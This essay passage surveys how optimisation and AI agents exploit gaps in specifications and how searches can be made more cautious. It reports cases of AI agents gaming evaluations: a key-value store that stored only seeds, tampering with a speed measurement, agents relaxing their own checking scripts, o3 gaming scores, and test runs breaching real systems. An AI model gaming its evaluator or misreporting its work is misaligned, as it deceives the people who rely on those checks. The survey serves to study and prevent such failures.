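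### How proved systems fail

Software offers the best evidence on how proved systems go wrong, because programmers have built whole systems around proofs. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues published a study of three distributed systems (programs that run across many computers) whose developers had proved important parts correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. None was in the proved protocols. Most were at the interface between the verified code and unverified parts such as the operating system, and a few were in the specifications or the verification tools. A testing kit aimed at those places could detect 13 of the 16.

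I read this as good news about proofs, on the whole.

The proofs held where they applied, and the remaining faults were in the assumptions around them. There is much less to test in those assumptions than in the whole program.

The assumptions extend to the hardware. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines running them. Krentsel and colleagues note that even without an attacker, a proof that stored data will survive a crash may rest on a wrong assumption about how the storage device saves data. In both cases, Zave and Jackson's *K* is false.

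There is also a limit to automated checking. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, considers rules that separate good from bad sequences of actions and always leave the agent at least one good option. He shows that no program can decide, for an arbitrary agent, whether it will always obey such rules. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out general tests for the behaviour of arbitrary programs. Jilk's result doesn't rule out a proof about one particular agent, and a designer can avoid the problem by keeping to a class of designs that a checker can handle, such as circuits of a fixed size. Jilk's practical worry is that developers would have to redo the proof after every change to the code. This is less of a worry now that AI systems are much better at writing proofs, but that improvement doesn't make *K* more accurate.

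### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

"Guaranteed safe AI" is an ambitious plan to build AI safety on proofs of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues want to check a powerful AI system's outputs with three components before the outputs affect anything. A world model describes what each output would do, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against both. These correspond to *M*, *R* and *E* in the design loop. The guarantee can be a proof that no violation happens in the model, or an upper limit on the probability of one.

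The plan doesn't depend on a complete specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context, and they count several levels below 7 as good enough. They also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan is provably safe in the model for *n* steps, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

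$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is one in a thousand, the formula gives about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. It is sound, but the verifier can't supply ε. Someone has to estimate ε from evidence about the world, and there may be little evidence about a new kind of system.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the plan, thinks it fails at this point. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the onboard software, but they had no proof about the landing, or even that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson doubts that anyone will soon have guarantees for DNA synthesis machines or drones, because the models would be too crude and nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. He also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, with the same wiring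 and no hidden defects.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that the guarantees apply to a model, but argues that the model can be true without being exact. It must be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and may also allow for things that can't. For example, a model can correctly say that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. For the bracket, an engineer could replace GE's four loads with every load up to some generous limit, from every direction.

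The two historical cases show the benefits and limits of this. Suppose the A320's designers had used a weaker *K*, in which an aircraft could be on the runway without weight on both legs or fast-turning wheels. *R* would no longer have followed, and the failed proof would have revealed the problem before any aircraft landed in a storm. A model of the Greenland radar in which strong echoes could appear without missiles would have covered echoes from the moon, even if nobody had thought of the moon. But in that model, no rule based on radar alone could both detect every attack and never raise a false alarm. The designers would have had to find another source of evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

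Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the system's behaviour with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup controller when they diverge. That could work for a power grid, but not for a stent, which has no backup to switch to once it is in the artery. She suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular machine, though a printed bracket would still need to be inspected for flaws. She agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and expects it to work best where the science is well established.

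Dickson and Ammann both accept that a proof covers only what its model describes. They disagree mainly about whether people, with AI assistance, can write models loose enough to be true but tight enough to prove something useful. Ammann cites existing uses in aviation and railways, which suggest that people sometimes can. But those fields have long records of what goes wrong, so they don't tell us much about newer fields.

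### Permitted lists and prohibited lists

A safety specification could list what is allowed and forbid everything else. Dalrymple and colleagues call such rules "conservative", meaning that compliance is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Much of the case against completeness assumes instead that a specification has to list every harm.

A prohibited list is adequate if it contains every harmful option, and a permitted list is adequate if it contains none. Only the prohibited list requires people to think of every harm, because it allows any option nobody considered, while a permitted list blocks it. Anyone writing a permitted list still has to show that each entry is harmless, but they only need to gather evidence about a limited group of options.

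Ammann gives an example from biology. No one can currently predict everything a new virus might do to a human body, but a DNA synthesis company could check whether any protein the virus makes can help it enter a human cell. If the company rules this out for every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, the virus can't infect people, and the company can make the sequence. The rule doesn't require a list of diseases. Ammann concedes that it would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

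The rule also protects only against the harm it was designed to prevent. A sequence could pass because it can't infect a human and still code for a toxin or a virus that destroys crops. A permitted list removes the need to list every route to a harm, but its writers still have to decide which harms count, and the earlier arguments about tacit and disputed intent apply to that decision too.

Jilk describes how a permitted list could govern an AI agent. A separate program would check each proposed action and allow it only if it kept the agent within the set of good histories. The developers could verify that small program once and leave it in place while the agent changed. But the program needs a rule it can compute, and there may be no computable rule that admits some class of good behaviour without also admitting bad behaviour. The program would then have to block the whole class. In the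 extreme case, the agent would do nothing, which is easy to prove safe.

For machine-designed parts, the main drawback of a permitted list is that it excludes novel designs. A list of established crown shapes would have excluded the edge bumps that gave the stent much of its improvement. It might also have prevented the crown tips from touching during crimping, which nobody had thought to prohibit. Whether to use such a list depends on how much the improvement is worth and how well a later test would catch unforeseen failures.

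In some systems, refusing to act is dangerous. The A320's lock on its spoilers and reversers was a small permitted list. It let them deploy only on positive evidence of a landing, which gave good protection against deployment in the air. At Warsaw, it kept them from deploying when the aircraft badly needed to slow down. A DNA synthesis company, by contrast, can usually turn down a doubtful order and lose little more than the sale. Where a refusal can kill people, the specification has to list wrongful refusal as a prohibited failure and set a maximum rate for it too.

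## How automated search exploits what was left out

GE's brief for the jet-engine bracket set no fatigue requirement, but an experienced engineer would probably have left some extra metal wherever the part flexes, because repeated loading starts cracks there. A search that minimises weight removes that metal, because it keeps the lighter of two candidates that both pass the stress test. After enough rounds, it has removed fatigue life wherever doing so saves weight.

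People respond to the same incentive, as the entrant who asked about a stress of 130.9 ksi did. Krentsel and colleagues give two reasons why AI agents respond more strongly: they are less reliable than human developers at filling in what a brief leaves out, and they try far more candidates, learning more about what the evaluator rewards from each benchmark score or failed test. Because the same evaluator then determines whether the design is acceptable, the winning design tends to fit the evaluator better than it fits the intent.

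### When an omission must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identified conditions under which this process always ends badly. In their model, a state of the world *s* is a list of *L* attributes, and a person's true utility *U*(*s*) rises with each. The attributes share limited resources, so a state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where the constraint function *C* also rises with each attribute. At the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a floor *b*ᵢ below which it can't fall. The machine receives a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and it changes the state until the proxy is as close as possible to its highest feasible value.

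**Theorem 1.** Suppose the proxy is continuous and increases with every attribute it includes. If the search converges to a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state.

When the search finishes, every unnamed attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on a named one.

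A floor may be perfectly tolerable, and a second theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. For a utility level *u*, take the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good, ignoring the floors:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}.$$

**Theorem 2.** Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every *u*. Then for any *u*, any proxy of the kind in Theorem 1 and any attribute that the proxy leaves out, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute's floor lies below it, full optimisation brings true utility down to *u* or lower. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some *u*, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

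Compactness means, roughly, that continuing to change the world in any one direction eventually makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. This is usually true when each attribute brings diminishing returns or takes steadily more resources to increase.

Suppose a part has 10 units of a resource to divide between strength and fatigue life. The owner's true utility is ln(strength) + ln(life), and life cannot fall below 0.1. The specification's only objective is to maximize strength.

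| Strength | Life | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

A search that starts from the balanced design (5, 5) ends at (9.9, 0.1), and utility falls from 3.22 to about −0.01. If it starts from (2, 8), utility rises at first, so the early results look good. By the end, a little extra life would be worth 99 times as much as the same amount of extra strength, but the score doesn't include life. With the floor on life at 0.001, utility would drop to −4.6, and it would fall without limit as the floor approached zero.

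Real design problems often don't meet these conditions, probably most commonly because the attributes don't compete. A smoother curve can make a part stronger and help it last longer without using more metal, in which case a search for strength also improves the part's life. The stent was a mixed case, because damage at its worst spot fell along with the score but the crimping force rose.

A high floor also limits the loss. If some other requirement keeps life at 3 units or more, the search stops at (7, 3), and utility falls only to 3.04. If true utility were simply strength plus life, every way of dividing the 10 units would be worth 10, and the omission would cost nothing. The compactness condition excludes that case. Both theorems also concern where a search ends up, so a search that stops early may stop while utility is still rising. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that gains in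 a suitably chosen proxy are real gains if the machine keeps every unnamed attribute fixed, an idea behind some of the remedies inside the search.)

### Exploits in hardware

The theorems are about things the owner values but didn't mention. Search can exploit omissions in the description of the world just as easily. In the classic example, from the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a corner of a reprogrammable chip as a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He scored every candidate on the real chip and gave the circuit no clock, which a human designer would normally use to time the signals.

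The final circuit worked, as Thompson reported in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), but it did worse when he disabled certain cells that had no wiring through which they could affect the output. It seemed to depend on analogue effects in that particular piece of silicon. It also did worse in a different area of the same chip, and it was reliable only over a range of about 10 °C, roughly the range in which it had evolved. The score did not favour circuits that would work under other conditions. In later experiments, Thompson scored each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, so circuits that relied on one chip's quirks did badly and evolution favoured more robust designs.

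*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected solutions, including a similar one from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell wanted to evolve a circuit that oscillated at 25 kHz, and they deliberately left out the capacitors that would normally set the frequency. They gave credit for any output, even noise, and checked its steadiness over samples of only 2 milliseconds. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly without oscillating stably. Tracks on its circuit board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio waves from nearby computers.

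A case from fusion research is closer to the resource model. In a 2022 experiment, a team trained a neural network to control the magnets of a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists hadn't thought possible. It did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to do it again. The objective included stability but not the condition of the machine, although any engineer at the site would have known not to use the coils that way.

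Some of these surprises are welcome. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design quantum optics experiments, and it found a 10-dimensional entangled state using equipment that he believed could produce at most nine dimensions. The design was sound despite exceeding Krenn's estimate, and it led to new work connecting quantum optics with graph theory. Both this search and Thompson's produced unexpected results, and only a separate investigation could distinguish the discovery from the fault.

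### A key-value store that regenerated its data

In a recent software example, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, had AI agents write key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The score was operations per second on a benchmark, and tests checked that each read returned the value last written.

After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed jumped sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handled reads. The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small seed. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on each read. In the team's standard workload of 250 million values of 100 bytes, that would take 4 gigabytes instead of 25. Everything then fitted in fast memory,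 and every test passed because every returned byte was correct. The program would have been useless for real data, such as customers' addresses, which can't be recalculated from a seed.

Krentsel and colleagues trace the exploit to the requirements, which never stated that the store had to keep arbitrary values, and to the benchmark, which used predictable values. They admit they hadn't thought to specify that a store must keep the data it is given. A human expert would probably have rejected the design whatever its score.

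The code alone may not show whether a shortcut is an exploit or a good optimisation, because that can depend on where the system will operate. In another run, the agent skipped the usual hash function, which turns a key into a storage position, and used the key itself as the position. This made the store 17% faster, but it worked only because the keys in the test were consecutive whole numbers. With most real keys, the store would have returned wrong data without warning. If the intended users do have consecutive keys, however, the shortcut is a good design, and Liu and colleagues recommend stating in the specification that the keys are consecutive.

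### Why one patch may lead to the next

In the mid-2010s Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, named two parts of this pattern. One is the **unforeseen maximum**, an option that scores higher than anything the people who wrote the objective had in mind. People usually check an objective by picturing designs they might build themselves and asking whether the best of those would score well. Whoever wrote the key-value benchmark could have pictured dozens of clever caching schemes without thinking of a store that kept no values.

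When people prohibit a bad design, the search selects the highest-scoring option that remains, which Yudkowsky calls the **nearest unblocked strategy**. If the prohibition covers only the design people have seen, that option may well be a close variant with the same fault. For example, an AI told to make people happy but forbidden to give them one drug might give them a similar one.

A patch can also move the loss to a different attribute. Suppose the 10 units now have to cover strength, life and a third attribute, corrosion resistance, with a floor of 0.1 for each and true utility equal to the sum of the three logarithms. An equal division gives a utility of 3.61. Maximising strength alone gives (9.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a utility of −2.32. After some parts crack, the engineers add a requirement for at least 3 units of life. The search now produces (6.9, 3, 0.1), with a utility of 0.73. This is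 a large improvement, but the part will corrode because the search still reduces corrosion resistance, which nobody has mentioned, to its floor.

Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the playing area at first had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, the hiders learned to keep ramps from the seekers by pushing them through the new outer walls at just the right angle, and the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes through a quirk in the simulated physics. In a newer example, an agent working on key-value stores tried three unrelated shortcuts in a single run of 50 rounds, and each needed its own fix. The subtlest corrupted about one read in 225 million, and ten code audits had missed it.

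A patch that adds a minimum standard protects only what the standard measures. *InferenceBench* (2026), a test in which agents speed up language-model servers, required each server to stay nearly as accurate as the original. One submission got 122 of 500 questions right, just above the pass mark of 121.6, but its reported speed was an impossible 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second. It had interfered with the speed measurement, which the accuracy check didn't cover.

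Stronger search can also find loopholes in a specification that seemed sound. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle, deep underground. An agent guided by a language model was credited with success 40% of the time, far more often than earlier agents, by exploiting a loophole that those weaker agents hadn't found. It stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters look like the Oracle to the scoring program.

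### Patches that hold

Some fixes do last, as far as anyone has reported. The tokamak team removed the auxiliary coils from the controller's options and retrained it, and the new controller kept the plasma stable without the strain. An agent playing *Pokémon Red* got a reward for seeing new screens, so it spent its time watching animated flowers and water. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the map.

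Stating the missing requirement is sometimes enough. Liu and colleagues gave an agent a memory budget of 8 gigabytes, and its program used the whole budget while idle and crashed within 30 seconds. When they added a field for spare capacity to the specification, the same agent left about 15% free. The agent had only overlooked the need for spare memory, so the fix didn't have to withstand a search that would benefit from evading it.

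For exploits that do raise the score, the more durable fixes seem to remove the scoring advantage. A rule against random-number generators in the read code would have left open other ways to regenerate the values. Liu and colleagues also added a hidden random ingredient to the values on each run, so no method, even one nobody has thought of, can work them out from the key. For the store that used keys as positions, they shuffled the keys with a seed the agent couldn't see. Thompson's use of several chips was the same kind of fix, since it penalised dependence on any one chip's quirks without anyone having to list them.

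Taking the evaluator out of the designer's control can work similarly. In *Grounding SWE-Agent Decisions in Architecture-0 Design*, Wang and Liu (2026) had AI agents plan software systems before any code existed. When the agents wrote their own checking scripts, they invented hardware figures or relaxed the performance targets until their plans passed. Wang and Liu then moved the calculations to a separate program that the agents couldn't edit, and report that this eliminated both kinds of gaming. The agents still sometimes reinterpreted the requirements, which is an error in the plan's meaning rather than its arithmetic.

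The evidence that patches hold is weaker than it looks, because researchers usually stop looking once the behaviour they disliked is gone. The finished key-value stores passed every test, including those added during the runs, but Liu and colleagues found more faults when they reviewed the stores for real use. For example, none of the stores reclaimed old storage space, because a 30-second benchmark never fills the storage. One silently overwrote old data when it ran out of room.

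### How often exploits occur

The cases in *AI Finds A Way* were chosen because they surprised someone, so they show that exploits occur in many fields but can't be used to estimate how often. Exploits can be counted in a few studies from 2025 and 2026, where they occurred in anywhere from almost no runs to nearly a third.

To compare with their own system, Liu and colleagues gave the same 18 specifications to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Opus 4.7 without the extra auditing. They describe four of the 18 results as reward hacks. One store truncated values to fit a fixed space, and another postponed work until a phase that the benchmark didn't time. The sample is small, and an open-ended speed target probably encourages exploits more than most specifications do.

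METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of research-engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought this was probably because the whole scoring function was visible to o3 in the first set. The fortyfold difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on how the evaluation works.

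Two other figures are easy to misread. Krentsel and colleagues cite a study in which 7.8% of the software fixes accepted by a popular benchmark failed the developers' own tests, but many of those failures may be ordinary bugs that the benchmark missed. They also cite a review of 141,006 test runs, in three of which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. That is about one run in 47,000, but the break-ins were possible only where a faulty set-up had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the rate among those runs must be higher.

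Definitions of reward hacking also differ. *SpecBench* (2026) counts a change as reward hacking if it improves the public score without improving a private one, which would include innocent overfitting to the public examples. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) looks at small programs that speed up the training of AI models. It counts a program as reward hacking if it crashes in real training or keeps less than half of its measured speed-up there. Suppose a program doubles the speed in an isolated test but adds only 30% in real training. It would count as a hack under the second definition but not the first, because it brings some real improvement.

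The published pass rates for physical parts don't measure how often designs exploit omissions in their specifications. The benchmarks for photonic chips and brackets record how often a design satisfies its stated requirements in simulation, so a design that exploits an omission counts as a pass.

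## Search methods that allow for missing requirements

In most of the cases so far, people repaired a specification after seeing a bad result. Some methods instead change how the designer searches, so that a missing requirement does less harm even if nobody knows it is missing. Each method has a drawback, usually lower performance or a demand on somebody's time.

### Inverse reward design

People who write an objective usually picture particular situations, and the objective is good evidence of what they want only in those situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues built a method on this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her objective has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the objective literally may drive through it.

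The objective is a list of weights, one for each feature of the robot's behaviour, such as the number of steps on grass. Call the weights Alice wrote $\tilde w$, the weights she really wants $w$, and the environment she pictured $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in $\tilde M$. The method assumes that Alice tends to write objectives that work well in the environment she pictured:

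$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi).$$

A larger β means that Alice is better at writing objectives. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a candidate *w* is what she wants:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

*P*(*w*) is the probability of *w* before anyone reads Alice's objective, and *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every objective she could have written. $\tilde M$ contains no lava, so none of those objectives could have produced a step on lava there. The weight on lava has no effect on the fraction, so Alice's objective gives no evidence about that weight.

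The robot then draws several plausible sets of weights and picks the route with the highest worst-case score. Suppose each step costs 1 point and the sampled weights on lava range from +5 to −20 per step. A six-step shortcut with two steps on lava scores −46 in the worst case, against −10 for a ten-step detour, so the robot takes the detour. Under Alice's literal objective, the shortcut would win with −6.

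Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tested this on computer-generated maps. The training map had only dirt, grass and a target, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier trained only on the three safe terrains labelled the squares first, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

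The same reasoning applies to the jet-engine bracket. If every bracket GE's engineers pictured had plenty of fatigue life, they would have written the same brief whether or not they cared about fatigue. A cautious search would then keep fatigue life near the familiar level, but only if the simulation produced some number related to fatigue, because the method can't represent uncertainty about the weight of a feature it doesn't have. The true objective, or something close to it, must also be among the method's candidates. The method also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, so the robot would steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the uncertainty would be better used to decide what to ask the designer.

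### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, a method that doesn't try to infer intent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantiliser starts from an ordinary range of designs, called the base distribution *D*, such as the designs human engineers would submit. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it copies the engineers, and as *q* approaches zero it approaches a maximiser.

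Its guarantee takes two lines to derive. The best fraction has total probability *q* under *D*, so restricting the choice to it multiplies the probability of each design by at most 1/*q*:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Let *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 be the harm that design *a* would do. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all designs gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

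Expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of a design drawn at random from the ordinary range. If one ordinary design in a million is catastrophic and *q* = 0.01, the chance of picking a catastrophic one is at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows which designs are catastrophic or why. The chance reaches the limit only if all the catastrophic designs score in the top 1%, whereas a maximiser would be certain to pick a catastrophic design if it had the highest score.

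Taking the best of *N* random designs gives a similar guarantee, with *N* in place of 1/*q*, because a catastrophic design can't be chosen unless it is in the sample. For the best of 100, the chance of choosing one is again at most one in 10,000. A sample of a million would have a 63% chance of containing at least one catastrophic design.

The guarantee is useful only if failures are rare in the base distribution. Suppose GE had used its 700 or so contest entries as that distribution, and 30% of them would crack from vibration because few entrants had considered it. For a quantiliser that samples from the top 1%, the upper limit on the probability of failure would be 0.3 divided by 0.01, or 30, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. In the actual contest, the ten lightest brackets that passed the simulation were roughly the best 1.4% of entries, and some of them bent.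 *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and asks where trusted distributions would come from. A base rate of one in a million is especially hard to establish, since 700 designs without a failure would be far too few.

The limit also weakens when an agent makes several choices separately. If two parts are dangerous only together and the agent quantilises each one, the factor becomes 1/*q*². With the same figures, the limit on the chance of choosing the catastrophic pair rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

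The same inequality limits the selection of rare, excellent designs as well as rare, catastrophic ones. An excellent bracket that engineers would submit once in a million tries has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being selected. The bumps on the stent's crowns would probably have been too unusual to be selected. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation for a similar reason, predicting that they would significantly reduce performance. That judgement concerns AI agents in general, but a company that needs one bracket might accept a slightly heavier one.

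Experiments give the idea modest support. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) trained agents on three simulated tasks with a flawed score, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. Quantilisers did better than maximisers on the true objective in all three tasks. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two tasks, and in the third only the strictest quantiliser (*q* = 0.01) did much better than imitation. Carey also shows that a bonus for ordinary-looking designs cannot replace random choice, because the search still settles on one design, and the hidden harm may be concentrated in it.

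### Penalties for changing what nobody mentioned

A search that keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly fixed can't trade those attributes away, but it can't change much else either. A penalty is a softer version. If the starting design has unmentioned attributes $a_i^0$, the search maximises

$$\text{score} - \lambda \sum_i (a_i - a_i^0)^2.$$

In the earlier example, a part has 10 units to divide between strength and fatigue life. The specification covers only strength, but true utility is ln(strength) + ln(life). The starting design has 2 units of strength and 8 of life, which gives a utility of 2.77.

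| Penalty weight λ | Strength | Life | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 0.05 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 6 | 3.18 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.93 |

A moderate penalty works well here, but a heavy one loses most of the possible gain. A penalty of 0.05 has no effect, because the search still gains by reducing life to its minimum. Nobody could choose λ from the score alone, since the score rises steadily as the penalty weakens.

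The stent study used hard limits instead of a penalty, most of them set at or near the original stent's values. The crimping force still rose in the pilot design because the optimisation model didn't calculate it. A penalty can apply only to measured attributes, so it helps with those that people forgot to limit, and much less with those they never thought of. A symmetrical penalty would also discourage improvements, such as the pilot design's lower worst-spot damage.

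Some alignment researchers have tried to avoid listing attributes. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and two colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, which can be random. The equivalent for a bracket might be to compute its stresses under 50 random loads that the specification doesn't list, and penalise large differences from the old bracket. This could reveal a weakness to sideways loads, but it wouldn't reveal corrosion.

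### Conservative surrogate models

When each simulation takes hours, designers often fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of a new design from earlier results. A search over a surrogate tends to find the designs that the surrogate overrates most, and these often lie far from any data. A conservative surrogate subtracts a margin for its own uncertainty:

$$\text{cautious score}(x) = \mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x),$$

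where μ is the prediction, σ its estimated error and κ the degree of caution. Suppose one stent resembles earlier designs and has a predicted strain reduction of 25%, give or take 3 points. Another looks like nothing in the data and has a prediction of 40%, give or take 20. With κ = 2, the familiar stent scores 19 and the strange one 0. (A designer who only wants to choose the next simulation may sensibly *add* the margin, to learn about unfamiliar designs.)

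The material model in the stent study did the opposite. It allowed Tosca to increase the strain far beyond the measured data without increasing the calculated stress. A conservative model would have treated those strains as failures, or at least as unknown.

Language models have a similar problem when a program generates *N* answers and keeps the one that a learned reward model scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies pessimism to this case, cites earlier findings that quality rises and then falls as *N* grows. It also cites evidence that ensembles, groups of models whose disagreement serves as σ, reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Models fitted to the same data can all make similar errors, which leaves σ small even though their predictions are wrong. For a part, σ usually measures uncertainty about what the simulator would calculate. If the simulator omits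 fatigue, the part can crack even when the surrogate predicts every simulated stress correctly and σ is small.

### Asking the user first

An agent can also ask what is missing. If an answer would change the design with probability *p*, the change would save a loss *L*, and the question costs *c* in time and patience, it is worth asking when

$$pL > c.$$

The agent that assumed a load of 200 newtons for a photographed shelf bracket could have taken a few seconds to ask what the owner meant to put on the shelf.

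Recent tests show large gains from questions like this. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs worth at least $4,000 each. An AI system with the complete requirements played the client.

| Share of tasks passed | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

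After asking, GPT-6 Astra scored 67%, the highest of the nine models. Part of the jump from 6% probably comes from the test format, because an agent that doesn't ask may have to guess the fixed way the hidden tests call each program. Li and colleagues also found that, depending on the model, agents later gave wrong answers on 2.8 to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

Real users often can't answer, because they haven't thought of the requirement either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real conversations with coding agents, and in 56 the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have come from the project's own files. The paper's benchmark, TiGanEval, tests agents on instructions with this kind of omission. In one task,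 a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the timed-out payments had usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

Each of the 64 tasks has five true requirements, and the user's instruction covers at most two. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of the tasks at its first attempt when given the full list, but only 11% when given the partial instruction. Completion rates for the eight frontier models tested fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Agents prompted to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user wants, as in inverse reward design, met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements than when they followed it literally. In 21 of 100 failures that the researchers audited, the agent ran a check that showed the violation but never fixed it. The test didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so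 the best agents may do better.

Agents also don't reliably notice that they should ask. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with unreadable text and allowed models to request information. GPT-5.6 Sol acted anyway in 81% of its responses in a simulated household, 95% in a simulated shop and 37% in a science environment. But more questions aren't always better. In *LHAW* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of its trials on one set of office tasks, yet gained more per question than any other model did on any of the benchmarks.

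### Adversarial review of the specification

Krentsel and colleagues recommend that, before a product goes into use, adversarial reviewers look for designs that satisfy the requirements and defeat the intent. In the notation of the design loop, the reviewer searches for a design *P*′ such that

$$E(P', R, M) = \text{pass}, \quad \text{but } P' \text{ violates } I.$$

A person has to judge the second half, because nobody has written *I* down. Judging an actual design is easier than checking a specification for gaps without one. Few people would think to require a database to store its data, but anyone shown a database that stores nothing would reject it.

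*TestJack* (2026) uses a related method to audit coding benchmarks. An AI agent looks for behaviour that the reference solution has but the official tests never check, and writes a test for it. Some of these behaviours follow from a sentence in the task, and the task's author expected any reader to infer the others. If it's unclear whether a requirement applies, the audit treats this as a flaw in the task description and doesn't count a solution that lacks the behaviour as wrong. An engineering team would need a similar rule, or its reviewer could overwhelm it with requirements that nobody wants.

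Language models have been weak at criticising requirements as written, which is a simpler task than finding missing ones. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 13 requirements from a NASA design challenge for a robotic mechanism on the International Space Station. Claude Opus 4.7 found a median of 33% of the defects that human experts had identified, and wrongly flagged 11% of the points the experts considered sound. Because sound points were much more common, about half of its warnings were false. The best Anthropic model found 47% of the defects. Models almost always missed requirements that were unnecessary or incorrect, which take engineering judgement to spot. The study used a single plain prompt and models released by April 2026. It assessed requirements one at a time, so it didn't test whether a model can find requirements missing from the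 whole set.

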